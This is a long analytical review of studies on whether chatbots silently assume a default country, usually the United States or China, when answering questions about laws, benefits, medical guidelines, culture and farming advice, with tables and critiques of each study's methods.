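Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed every country, law and agency name. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese. Wang and Suresh tested four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

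Each model received every prompt under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The first added no instruction, the second added an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and the third added an instruction to give only one answer, the model's "single best response". This produced 2,520 replies.

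A bilingual annotator labelled each reply with the country whose rules it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. Mentioning the IRS, the American tax agency, was enough for a reply to be labelled as the United States. A second person relabelled 150 replies and agreed with the first annotator on 83% of them. The table combines the results for the seven models, using the rates Wang and Suresh give for the American and Chinese groups.

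| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful assistant | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful assistant | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
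| Only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The two headline figures come from prompts that required a single answer. Models then used American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that requirement, only about a quarter of the English replies relied on American rules alone, and more than 70% did not commit to one country. Asking for a concise answer made little difference. In Chinese, about half the replies used China's rules whatever the instruction.

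The developer's home country does not explain the pattern. When the models had to give one answer, the Chinese models used American rules for 81% of the English prompts, and the American models did so for 70%. All seven models leaned the same way in every condition, though not equally. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules for 25% of English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%. The averages are uncertain because there are so few models. For example, without an added prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the American models' use of Chinese rules by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65.

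The labels also group replies that begin "In the United States" and invite the user to name another country with replies that describe American rules as if they applied everywhere, though the first kind is far less misleading. The rates for single countries are therefore upper limits on the rate of silent substitution, in which a model answers for a familiar country without saying so.

Wang and Suresh suggest that in training text, English words for public institutions appear mostly near mentions of American agencies, and Chinese words near mentions of mainland Chinese ones. They did not test this explanation. The translated prompts may also differ slightly in meaning, and companies may add hidden instructions that adapt replies to the user's language.

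### A migrant's question about unemployment insurance

One of the 60 prompts was "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". Suppose a cook from China quits a restaurant job in Germany and asks a chatbot in Chinese about unemployment benefits. A reply based on China's rules would explain that benefits are for people who lost their jobs involuntarily, which is true in China. In Germany, quitting usually delays and shortens the benefit but does not cancel it. The cook could wrongly conclude from the reply that there is nothing to claim and never contact the German employment agency.

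Asking in English might not help, because most American states also refuse benefits to people who quit without good cause. A fact-checker who didn't know where the cook lived would find nothing wrong with either reply, because the agencies named would be real and the information would match their websites.

Wang and Suresh cite a report in the magazine *CanadianSME* about accountants who had to correct AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

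People in poorly represented countries face the same problem more often when they use a language they share with a larger country. A question in English from Malawi can look exactly like one from Ohio. With no added prompt, 119 of the 420 English replies were specific to a single country, which was the United States or China in all but five cases. The audit included no African languages, so it cannot show which country a model would assume for a question in Chichewa.

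### When the American answer appears beside the local one

The bare phrases in that audit don't sound much like real questions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 complete questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" The questions named no country, and the researchers compared the replies with the correct answers for 49 places.

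Some countries share an answer with the United States by coincidence, so the researchers subtracted the share of matches that coincidence would produce:

US bias = share of replies containing the US answer − share of places where that answer is also correct

In languages other than English, half the replies contained the American answer, although it was correct in only 26% of cases. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

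Half is not the share of people who would have been misled, as the breakdown shows.

| What the reply did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for a phone code, it listed Korea, the US and Japan |
| Chose an answer that fits the US and only some countries sharing the language | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gave 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
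| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gave the date of the US Constitution |
| Explicitly compared the local answer with the American one | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it added English for comparison |

Most of the remaining matches were coincidences. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the Korean reply as American bias because nobody had asked about the United States. But that reply also said the code depends on location, which is what a user needs to know. The replies most likely to mislead are in the second and third rows, about 15% of the total.

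A model can also replace a small country's answers with those of a larger country that shares its language. Replies in Spanish included answers valid in Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than expected, and answers valid in Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. Replies in French overrepresented France and underrepresented Haiti, Congo and Mali. A place's representation rose with the logarithm of its population, which accounted for 41% of the variation. A Honduran might therefore get Mexican rules even from a model that doesn't favour American ones.

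Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and most of the researchers work at Google. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the 80 judgements they checked, and an OpenAI model produced almost the same ranking for American bias.

### Questions from real users

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on these questions and checked whether each reply assumed American laws, institutions or norms without any cue in the question. About 9% of replies did so without web search and 13% with it. Search reduced the share for Gemini but not for the other two.

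These rates look low compared with those in the audits, partly because the answers to many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, hardly depend on the country. The rate is probably higher among questions where the country matters. *LUCid* (2026), a test of how assistants adapt to individual users, included questions whose answers depend on location. Most replies assumed a Western setting instead of noting that the location was missing.

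### A default that resembles the United States

Two studies suggest that when a prompt names no country, a model often behaves as if the prompt had named the United States. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined internal activity in three open models before they answered questions about social norms in 75 countries. Naming the United States changed that activity least. The more a country's name changed the activity, the more it improved the model's answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Leaving out the name is therefore likely to worsen answers more for people in countries far from the default.

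The default does not necessarily match American life. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), four models rated everyday norms with and without a named society. For three of them, the ratings with no society named were closest to those the same model gave for the United States. But when the researchers compared the ratings with no society named to surveys from 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest. Americans could also get confident advice that does not fit their own country.

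When no country is named, a model may give no answer instead of assuming one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave no answer to 64% of one group of questions when the prompt supplied no context, while Gemma 2 27B answered all of them.

### Japan and the United States in 24 languages

Questions about culture give different results. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 open questions in each of 24 languages. A typical question was what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by "Choose yourself the place." Another model recorded which countries each reply mentioned, and was right on 98% of the 264 items the researchers checked.

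The title makes the effect sound larger than it was. About two-thirds of the questions led models to a country where the question's language is official, from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. As a foreign country, Japan came up about five times per 100 questions and the United States about four. Japan was the most common foreign country for five models and the United States for two, and they tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

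The averages conceal large differences between languages.

| Language of the question | Countries where it is official | Japan, per 100 questions | United States, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 27.4 | counted in the first column |
| Chinese | 48% | 19.5 | 13.8 |
| Korean | 59% | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| Spanish | 66% | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Swahili | 78% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Amharic | 77% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
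| Hausa | 51% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In English, models mentioned Japan almost as often as all the English-speaking countries combined. Mentions in English and Chinese made up 37% of all mentions of Japan as a foreign country. In the 22 languages for which both Japan and the United States are foreign, Japan was mentioned more often in 11 and the United States in the other 11.

The replies in less common languages mostly referred to countries where the language is spoken, but they drew on fewer places. The average model named 157 countries or regions in English and 38 in Amharic. The standard for a local answer is also loose, because it covers the whole country even when the language is official in only part of it. A Basque question answered with customs from Madrid would count as local because Basque is an official language in part of Spain.

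The prompt let the model pick a place, so none of these choices is a mistake in itself. Someone who asks for any example of a traditional dance loses little by getting a Japanese one. The results show which places models name first. They are only indirect evidence of what a model would assume about a user who had a particular place in mind.

### Where the clustering appears in training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, using only English prompts. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly a model's mentions were spread across countries. It is 1 if the model mentions every country equally often and 0 if it mentions only one. The OLMo models were the most informative because their developer publishes the intermediate versions.

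| Model | After the first stage | After training on example replies | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The clearest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned from example replies. Later training recovered part of the loss in some models. During fine-tuning, the number of countries the models mentioned rose, from 102 to 151 for OLMo 2 7B, but they also named the United States and Japan more often.

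Fernandez de Landa and colleagues write that tuning lowered entropy in every model, but their table shows a slight rise for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. They also had to turn the questions into unfinished sentences for the untuned models, and this change of format may explain some of the difference in entropy between tuned and untuned models.

Mor-Lan and colleagues controlled the format better by showing tuned and untuned models the same three examples. Tuned models gave the American answer more often, but the increase had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of answers they listed. Much of it may have come from models listing more answers and adding the American one without dropping the local one.

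Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning also raises confidence. The same stage of training could therefore make models more confident in their answers while reducing the range of places they draw on. Nobody has measured both effects in one set of models.

### Stock details in stories and travel text

Even when a prompt names a country, a model may write a story that could be set elsewhere. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories included national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

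In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how much of the vocabulary in a model's stories signals nationality. They asked five older models for children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, with five versions of each. They ranked words by how strongly they were associated with each nationality, then removed the top-ranked words until a trained classifier could no longer identify the nationality a story was written for. They had to remove only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary.

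The study also measured how similar the stripped stories were across countries, since stripping might have left a jumble that no classifier could sort. The stripped stories shared more four-word sequences than the originals did, which suggests that the model inserts names, foods and places into a common template. The study had no human-written stories for comparison, and a short request for a children's story on a set topic probably encourages a simple plot.

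The inserted details can also be offensive. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the details were offensive on average.

A name alone can bring in such assumptions. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave four chatbots the openings of two stories, using 12 names that suggest different South African communities. A continuation about Nompilo Tshuma included a poor neighbourhood and a family's sacrifices. One about Schalk, an Afrikaner name, included a bursary and an engineering society to join. The study relies on the researchers' own reading of 96 stories, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. Professional writers describe the reverse problem in *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing assistant. One asked for a Muslim character and got "a generic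 Muslim name", but nothing else in the story changed.

Models' descriptions of real places can be accurate but thin or one-sided. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports earlier findings that models recommend popular destinations too often, and that their travel advice for poorer countries names fewer places and gives less detail. In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), eight of the ten cities that models described most in terms of culture were Western, while seven of the ten they described most in terms of the economy were in Africa or Asia. A traveller who reads about Lagos only as a growing market learns little about why anyone would visit.

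### False details about the right place

*TALES* provides the best evidence on outright errors. It had six models write stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages, then recruited 108 people from 71 parts of India to judge five stories each, all set in their own area. The judges marked at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.4 per story.

Some of the details had no basis. A story that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier part of *TALES* sent a character to a market in Guntur that doesn't exist. Another placed stalls selling chicken near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where serving meat would violate religious custom. Other details belonged to the wrong community, as when one story called the floor decorations at a Kolkata wedding rangoli, a word used across India, instead of the Bengali alpana. An outsider would have no reason to doubt any of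 these details, and the market's precise name makes it more convincing.

The 88% includes clichés, unlikely events, faulty logic and language mistakes as well as factual errors. Judges marked four times as many problems in the languages with the least text as in English, and language mistakes increased the most. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in those languages, because the stories contained fewer cultural details to get wrong. Stories set in places with under 100,000 people typically had one more marked problem than those set in cities of over a million, mainly because they had more factual and cultural errors.

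A model can avoid mistakes by writing vaguely. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest marked problems, 3.5 per story, but also the fewest culture-specific items, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 problems and 87 such items, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Counting only errors would therefore rank Llama above Gemini.

Only one person judged each story, and people asked to look for misrepresentations will probably find more than ordinary readers would. Some prompts also invited clichés, for instance by asking for a story about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by testing geographic facts. Models gave more false information about Sucre in Bolivia, Cairo and Kabul than about New York.

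Silent substitution and invented detail need different checks. The cook in Germany needs to find out which country the advice is about, and a chatbot could prevent the mistake by asking where the cook lives. The visitor to Guntur has already named the town, and needs either a local source or a model that can detect when it has no market to recommend.

### What the prompts and replies leave out

Isolated prompts can exaggerate how often a model has to guess the country, because real conversations often contain clues such as a currency, a city or the name of a shop. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), adding clues such as Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, made models' interpretations differ more between cultures. Language is also a clue, though an unreliable one for migrants. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that even general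 requests for advice drew culturally different answers in different languages.

These audits recorded which country an answer relied on, or what was wrong with a story. None of them measured confidence as a token probability or a stated percentage. A reply that gives one country's rules without mentioning others is good evidence of unwarranted certainty about the user's location, but it does not show how strongly the model's internal probabilities favoured that country.

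The studies also examined only the models' replies, not whether users noticed the wrong country, asked again or acted on the advice. A Canadian accountant will recognise an American tax form at once, but a newcomer who is still learning which agency handles what may not. Wang and Suresh expect the burden of catching such errors to fall most heavily on such newcomers.

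## Advice graded by experts and records of real conversations

A model can give the wrong rule even when the question names the country. Catching the error takes someone who knows the local law or medicine, so studies in which experts grade advice are smaller than multiple-choice tests and cover fewer places. But they test more directly whether advice is right where the user lives, which is what the user needs to know.

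### Everyday legal problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave 100 everyday legal problems to three models from late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They took the problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, 25 each about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as a short scenario without local terms and set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One scenario is about how long a landlord can keep a former tenant's deposit. Starting from the same practical problem is a standard method in comparative law, because the statutes of different places vary too much in size and subject to compare directly.

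Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact section of a law, and summarise that section. It could also reply that no written law applied. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited sections and checked the summaries. They called an error minor if the summary was right in most essential respects and major if it was not. On the roughly one quarter of replies that both lawyers graded, their agreement beyond chance was 0.66, where 1 is perfect.

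| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | No law cited | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 46% | 21% | 24% | 9% | 45% |
| London | 35% | 17% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Sydney | 29% | 15% | 46% | 10% | 61% |

The last column overstates how often users would have got a wrong answer, because it includes minor errors. On the deposit question for Los Angeles, for example, one model correctly said 21 days but cited the wrong subsection. One major error came in a Sydney scenario that asked what happens to a criminal case if the defendant flees. The model cited a section of a real New South Wales act and said it let the court issue an arrest warrant, but that section lets offenders challenge the loss of their parole. Only 0.5% of replies cited a law that does not exist, so a user who checked only that the act was real would usually have found it.

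The error rates also count every "no law" reply as harmless, and 75 of those 86 replies came from Gemini. When Gemini cited a law for Sydney, its summary was accurate in 13 of 76 cases. GPT-4o had the sharpest rise in major errors, from 13% in Los Angeles to 40% in London and 38% in Sydney.

Some of the difference between cities may come from how their laws are organised, since a few large codes may be easier for models to recall. California gathers much of its law into such codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. But this would not explain why Sydney did worse than London. The choice of problems could also favour Los Angeles, since the original posts contained American terms such as "DMV" that the researchers had to remove.

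### A national law and a state law

A comparison within Sydney avoids part of this difficulty. The models cited the Fair Work Act, an employment law covering all of Australia, 33 times, and 39% of those replies contained an error. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales, 32 times and never summarised it with full accuracy.

The same contrast appears in the results by topic. The table gives the share of replies with any error, with major errors in brackets.

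| Topic | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% (28%) | 48% (33%) | 41% (33%) |
| Family | 43% (28%) | 55% (37%) | 56% (37%) |
| Crime and traffic | 41% (11%) | 55% (37%) | 68% (52%) |
| Housing | 55% (29%) | 61% (41%) | 79% (61%) |

The models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles on employment, where Australian law is mostly national. Their error rate was 24 to 27 percentage points higher for Sydney on housing and on crime and traffic, where state law dominates. Curran and colleagues suggest that more web pages discuss laws that cover more people, which would put more text about those laws in the training data, but they could not inspect that data. The models may also have confused one state's laws with another's, because other Australian states have tenancy acts with similar names.

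The study suggests that errors grow as a jurisdiction gets smaller, but all three cities are rich, English-speaking and heavily documented. It therefore doesn't show how often the same models would misstate the tenancy law of Malawi.

Evidence from India is more limited. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had law students rate the work of five models from early 2024 and a junior lawyer on one consumer dispute, about an insect in a drink. The students rated the models highly for drafting and spotting legal issues, often at least as highly as the lawyer, but the models frequently invented material in legal research. Hemrajani also cites an earlier test in Hong Kong, where ChatGPT did well in jurisprudence and international tax law but failed employment law and company law, which depend on local rules. A single Indian dispute with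 no American counterpart can't show where India falls on the gradient, but it does show how a model can produce a professional-looking document around law it has made up.

### Agreement across samples as a warning sign

Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and graded only the most common reply. They also recorded how many of the ten replies matched word for word. Replies that recurred more often contained fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that errors fell with every increase in agreement.

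These correlations are of limited use to an individual. They appear to compare the average error rate at each level of agreement, from one matching reply to ten, so they rest on about ten averages. If the error rate fell steadily from 70% at the lowest level to 40% at the highest, the correlation would be a perfect −1, but 40% of the fully consistent replies would still be wrong. The correlation was also weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, which could be due to chance by the usual statistical standard.

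Exact matching is also a crude test because it counts two replies that state the same law in different words as a disagreement. The researchers ran the models at the setting that gives the most repeatable output. An ordinary chatbot varies its wording more, so the same cut-off would not work for it.

As in Grimbly's tests, agreement between repeated replies is a weak reason to believe them. But a tenant in Sydney who asks three times and gets three different section numbers has reason to doubt the answers.

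### Fact-checking claims from richer and poorer regions

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) covered more of the world with a simpler task. They collected 600 claims from news published between 2017 and 2023, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. Three models from 2024 labelled each claim true, false or unclear. The researchers then compared the results for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific with those for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The first group is richer on the whole, though Asia-Pacific includes many poor countries.

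| Model | Correct, richer regions | Correct, poorer regions | Correct, Africa | Wrong verdicts, all 600 | "Unclear", all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | 43% | 26 | 184 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | 66% | 42 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 75.3% | 67% | 100 | 7 |

Every model scored 14 to 19 points lower on the poorer regions. But Coelho and colleagues count "unclear" as incorrect, so the scores combine two very different kinds of behaviour.

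GPT-4o seldom gave a wrong verdict. The totals imply that at least 108 of its 184 "unclear" labels were for claims from the poorer regions. A well-calibrated model should use that label more where its knowledge is weaker, as GPT-4o did. Llama almost never used it, and at least 67 of its 100 wrong verdicts were about the poorer regions. Most of its errors were false claims it accepted (89) rather than true ones it rejected (11). Only Llama's results clearly fit the pattern of equal confidence but unequal accuracy across regions.

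The same distinction affects how to interpret a second experiment, in which the models could consult Wikipedia. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65% to 33%, which Coelho and colleagues describe as worse than guessing. But its wrong verdicts also fell, from 26 to 7, because it called two-thirds of the claims unclear, which made it nearly useless as a fact-checker but not misleading. Llama still gave 95 wrong verdicts, and its accuracy on African claims fell from 67% to 58%.

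When the researchers supplied the article behind each claim, every model scored at least 97% in every region. For false claims, that article was a fact-check, so the task was mostly reading comprehension. Still, the result suggests that the regional gap comes more from missing information than from an inability to handle African news. The claims differed between regions, so some of the gap may arise because the claims were more obscure in some regions.

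### Health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

Real chat histories show what people actually ask, which prepared questions can't. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, they identified 15,555 about health.

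Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the reply included suitable warnings. Each conversation was given the score of its lowest-rated reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. The median score was 6 in every country, but between a fifth and a quarter of conversations were high-risk.

The users in 5,657 conversations had revealed something relevant in earlier chats, such as a chronic illness. Gemini scored these conversations a second time, using a profile drawn from the earlier chats.

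| Country | Health conversations | High-risk, all | High-risk, those with a history, scored alone | The same ones, scored with the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Including the history raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 points. In one Indian conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for toning muscle. Gemini rated this advice 6 without the history and 1 with the history, which showed that the user had undergone surgery on the small intestine.

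Part of the rise could come from instructing the judge to look for vulnerabilities and letting it deduct a point for users who had many. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella answer that the separate ratings for likelihood, severity and warnings moved the same way, although their scales had not changed. This supports their finding, but the judge made those ratings right after searching the profile for problems, which may have influenced them. The comparison also assumes that ChatGPT could have known what the user had said in earlier chats, which depends on its memory features.

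Newer versions of ChatGPT did not score as safer. The next table covers conversations that a single version handled from start to finish.

| Country | High-risk with GPT-3.5 | High-risk with GPT-5.1 | High-risk with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The rise up to GPT-5.1 also appeared within individuals, which makes it less likely that the only cause was different people asking different things. Among 240 people who asked health questions of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. The scoring rule may contribute, since a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad reply, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella list longer conversations among the possible causes. The GPT-5.2 figures rest on as few as 30 conversations in a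 country, and the data end before the models of mid-2026. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

### Why those conversations do not isolate local knowledge

The donated conversations come from countries where overconfidence about local matters is a reasonable worry, but they can't show that overconfidence caused the risk. There is no comparison group from a richer country, where Gemini's scoring might have produced the same rate of one in five. The donors were also paid online workers, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, and don't represent their countries.

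The kinds of failure also make a lack of local knowledge a less likely explanation. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 and a missing referral to a professional in 56. ChatGPT offered a weight-gain plan to a severely malnourished person without suggesting a doctor, and listed only harmless causes for chest pain on exertion. Both replies would be dangerous anywhere. The missing referrals are still relevant to overconfidence, because the model should have acknowledged its limits and did not.

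No clinician checked the scores, and nobody tracked what happened to the users. The researcher's reading supports the high-risk labels but does not show whether Gemini rated any dangerous replies as safe.

A judge can also have regional blind spots. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues of a chatbot that gave Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health. A standard set of grading criteria marked its culturally appropriate answers as wrong. It penalised dietary advice for India because the fish did not match a list for the American market, and breastfeeding advice because it left out United States federal law. Gemini graded the donated conversations by different criteria, but a model that judges by American norms could reject sound local advice and miss advice that is wrong only locally.

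Simulated patients give researchers more control. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella summarise a 2024 study in which Si and colleagues presented ChatGPT with diseases common in low- and middle-income countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, and its diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23. A correct diagnosis may make the prescription more convincing. With 27 trials, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 68% and 94%, and the summary gives no matching trials for diseases typical of rich countries.

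### National guidelines for antibiotics

Testing a model's local knowledge separately from its general knowledge requires questions whose right answers differ between countries. Medicine has many such questions because, as *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes, diagnostic thresholds, approved drugs and routes to treatment vary between health systems.

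In *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) tested language models' advice on antibiotics, for which countries write their own guidelines based on local drug resistance. They gave 24 short patient cases to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small version of Llama 3.1, and compared the replies with the guidelines of four countries. The table shows averages across the six models.

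| Country | Cited some guideline | Cited the right guideline | Right antibiotic | Right dose and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 99% | 73% | 85% | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 99% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Ireland | 97% | 20% | 83% | 18% |
| Norway | 99% | 8% | 56% | 6% |

The first two columns come close to measuring overconfidence directly. The models almost always supplied a reference, wherever the patient lived, but for Norway no model cited the right one more than 13% of the time. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the presence of a citation that a model was less reliable there.

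For Ireland, the models usually chose the right antibiotic but cited the wrong document, probably because the same drugs treat the same infections in many countries. Accuracy fell further on dose and duration, which depend more on local guidance. The general practitioners who took the same test, one from each country, all named their own national guidelines but got the dose and duration right in only 50% to 75% of cases. All the questions were in English, so the Norwegian results may reflect both limited knowledge and the difficulty of matching English questions to Norwegian documents.

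Models are generally poor at naming guidelines. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models on 32,155 recommendations from two international bodies and nine countries and regions, none of them poor. The models recognised the content of 71% to 90% of the recommendations but gave the right title for only 4% to 30%. The Norwegian failure is therefore an extreme case of a common weakness, and a bad citation on its own is weak evidence that a model knows little about a country.

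### Australian rules and the models of late 2026

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is the most recent test of local medical knowledge. Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about Australian rules on subsidised medicines, doctors' billing, vaccination and screening, professional duties and urgent symptoms. He put them to 28 models between July and October 2026. The instructions told the models to follow Australian rules and explicitly allowed them to decline, so none had to guess.

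| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

The best models now answer questions about these rules far more accurately than the weakest, but accuracy did not predict how often a model declined to answer. Mistral Small never declined, although nearly half its answers were wrong, and 24 of the 28 models declined fewer than one question in twenty. On five further vaccination questions, the official guideline gives no directive, so the right response was to say so. The models gave one anyway in 82% of their answers.

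Epstein also repeated the questions with the text of the relevant rule attached. In 791 cases, a model answered incorrectly without the rule, with it, or both. In 684 of these, the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. The models could apply Australian rules but could not reliably recall them. Accuracy was lowest on drug subsidies, at 56%, and highest on vaccination and screening, at 88%.

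Epstein could trace the source of the false rule in 153 of the 571 wrong answers from the ten models tested in July. Two-thirds of these answers gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a rule that he confirmed does not exist anywhere. On one question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of the 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from foreign guidance. Models therefore still give advice from the wrong country even when the instructions name the right one, but outdated information seems to be the larger problem. An old rule has had years to spread across the web, while a new one may appear on a single government page.

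The test also included twenty questions about care for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The models did no worse on these than on other questions of the same type, which thin representation would not predict. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a moderate gap in either direction. The questions also covered government rules about a community rather than knowledge held within it.

The benchmark has no American version, so it can't show that models know Australian rules less well than American ones. Epstein wrote the answer key alone, and no other clinician has reviewed it. He found that one of his own answers, about rheumatic fever, relied on an outdated source, so 19 models had been marked wrong for giving the current rule.

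### Crop advice

Farming advice depends on place even more than medical advice does, because soil, climate and pests vary as well as the law. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts a typical vague reply, to apply fertiliser appropriately, with an actionable one, to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare 21 and 45 days after transplanting. The vague reply is never wrong, but it doesn't help the farmer. The specific one could save a harvest in one district and waste a farmer's money in another. A model that starts giving specific advice without local knowledge will therefore sound more helpful while being more dangerous.

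One response is to make a model consult local documents. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, built such a system for North Carolina. It ranks each document by how well it matches the question and how close its region is to the farmer:

score = (1 − α) × match + α × 1/(1 + distance)

With α at 0.5, a distant document with a match of 0.9 and a distance of 1 scores 0.70, while a local document with a match of only 0.7 scores 0.85. Fanuel and colleagues report 10% to 20% fewer hallucinations than leading general models on 160 questions. An obvious weakness of the formula is that it would rank a pesticide guide from just over a border almost as high as a local one, even though the law changes at the border. North Carolina also has a large public library of farm advice to draw on, whereas a region with little text would have few documents to rank.

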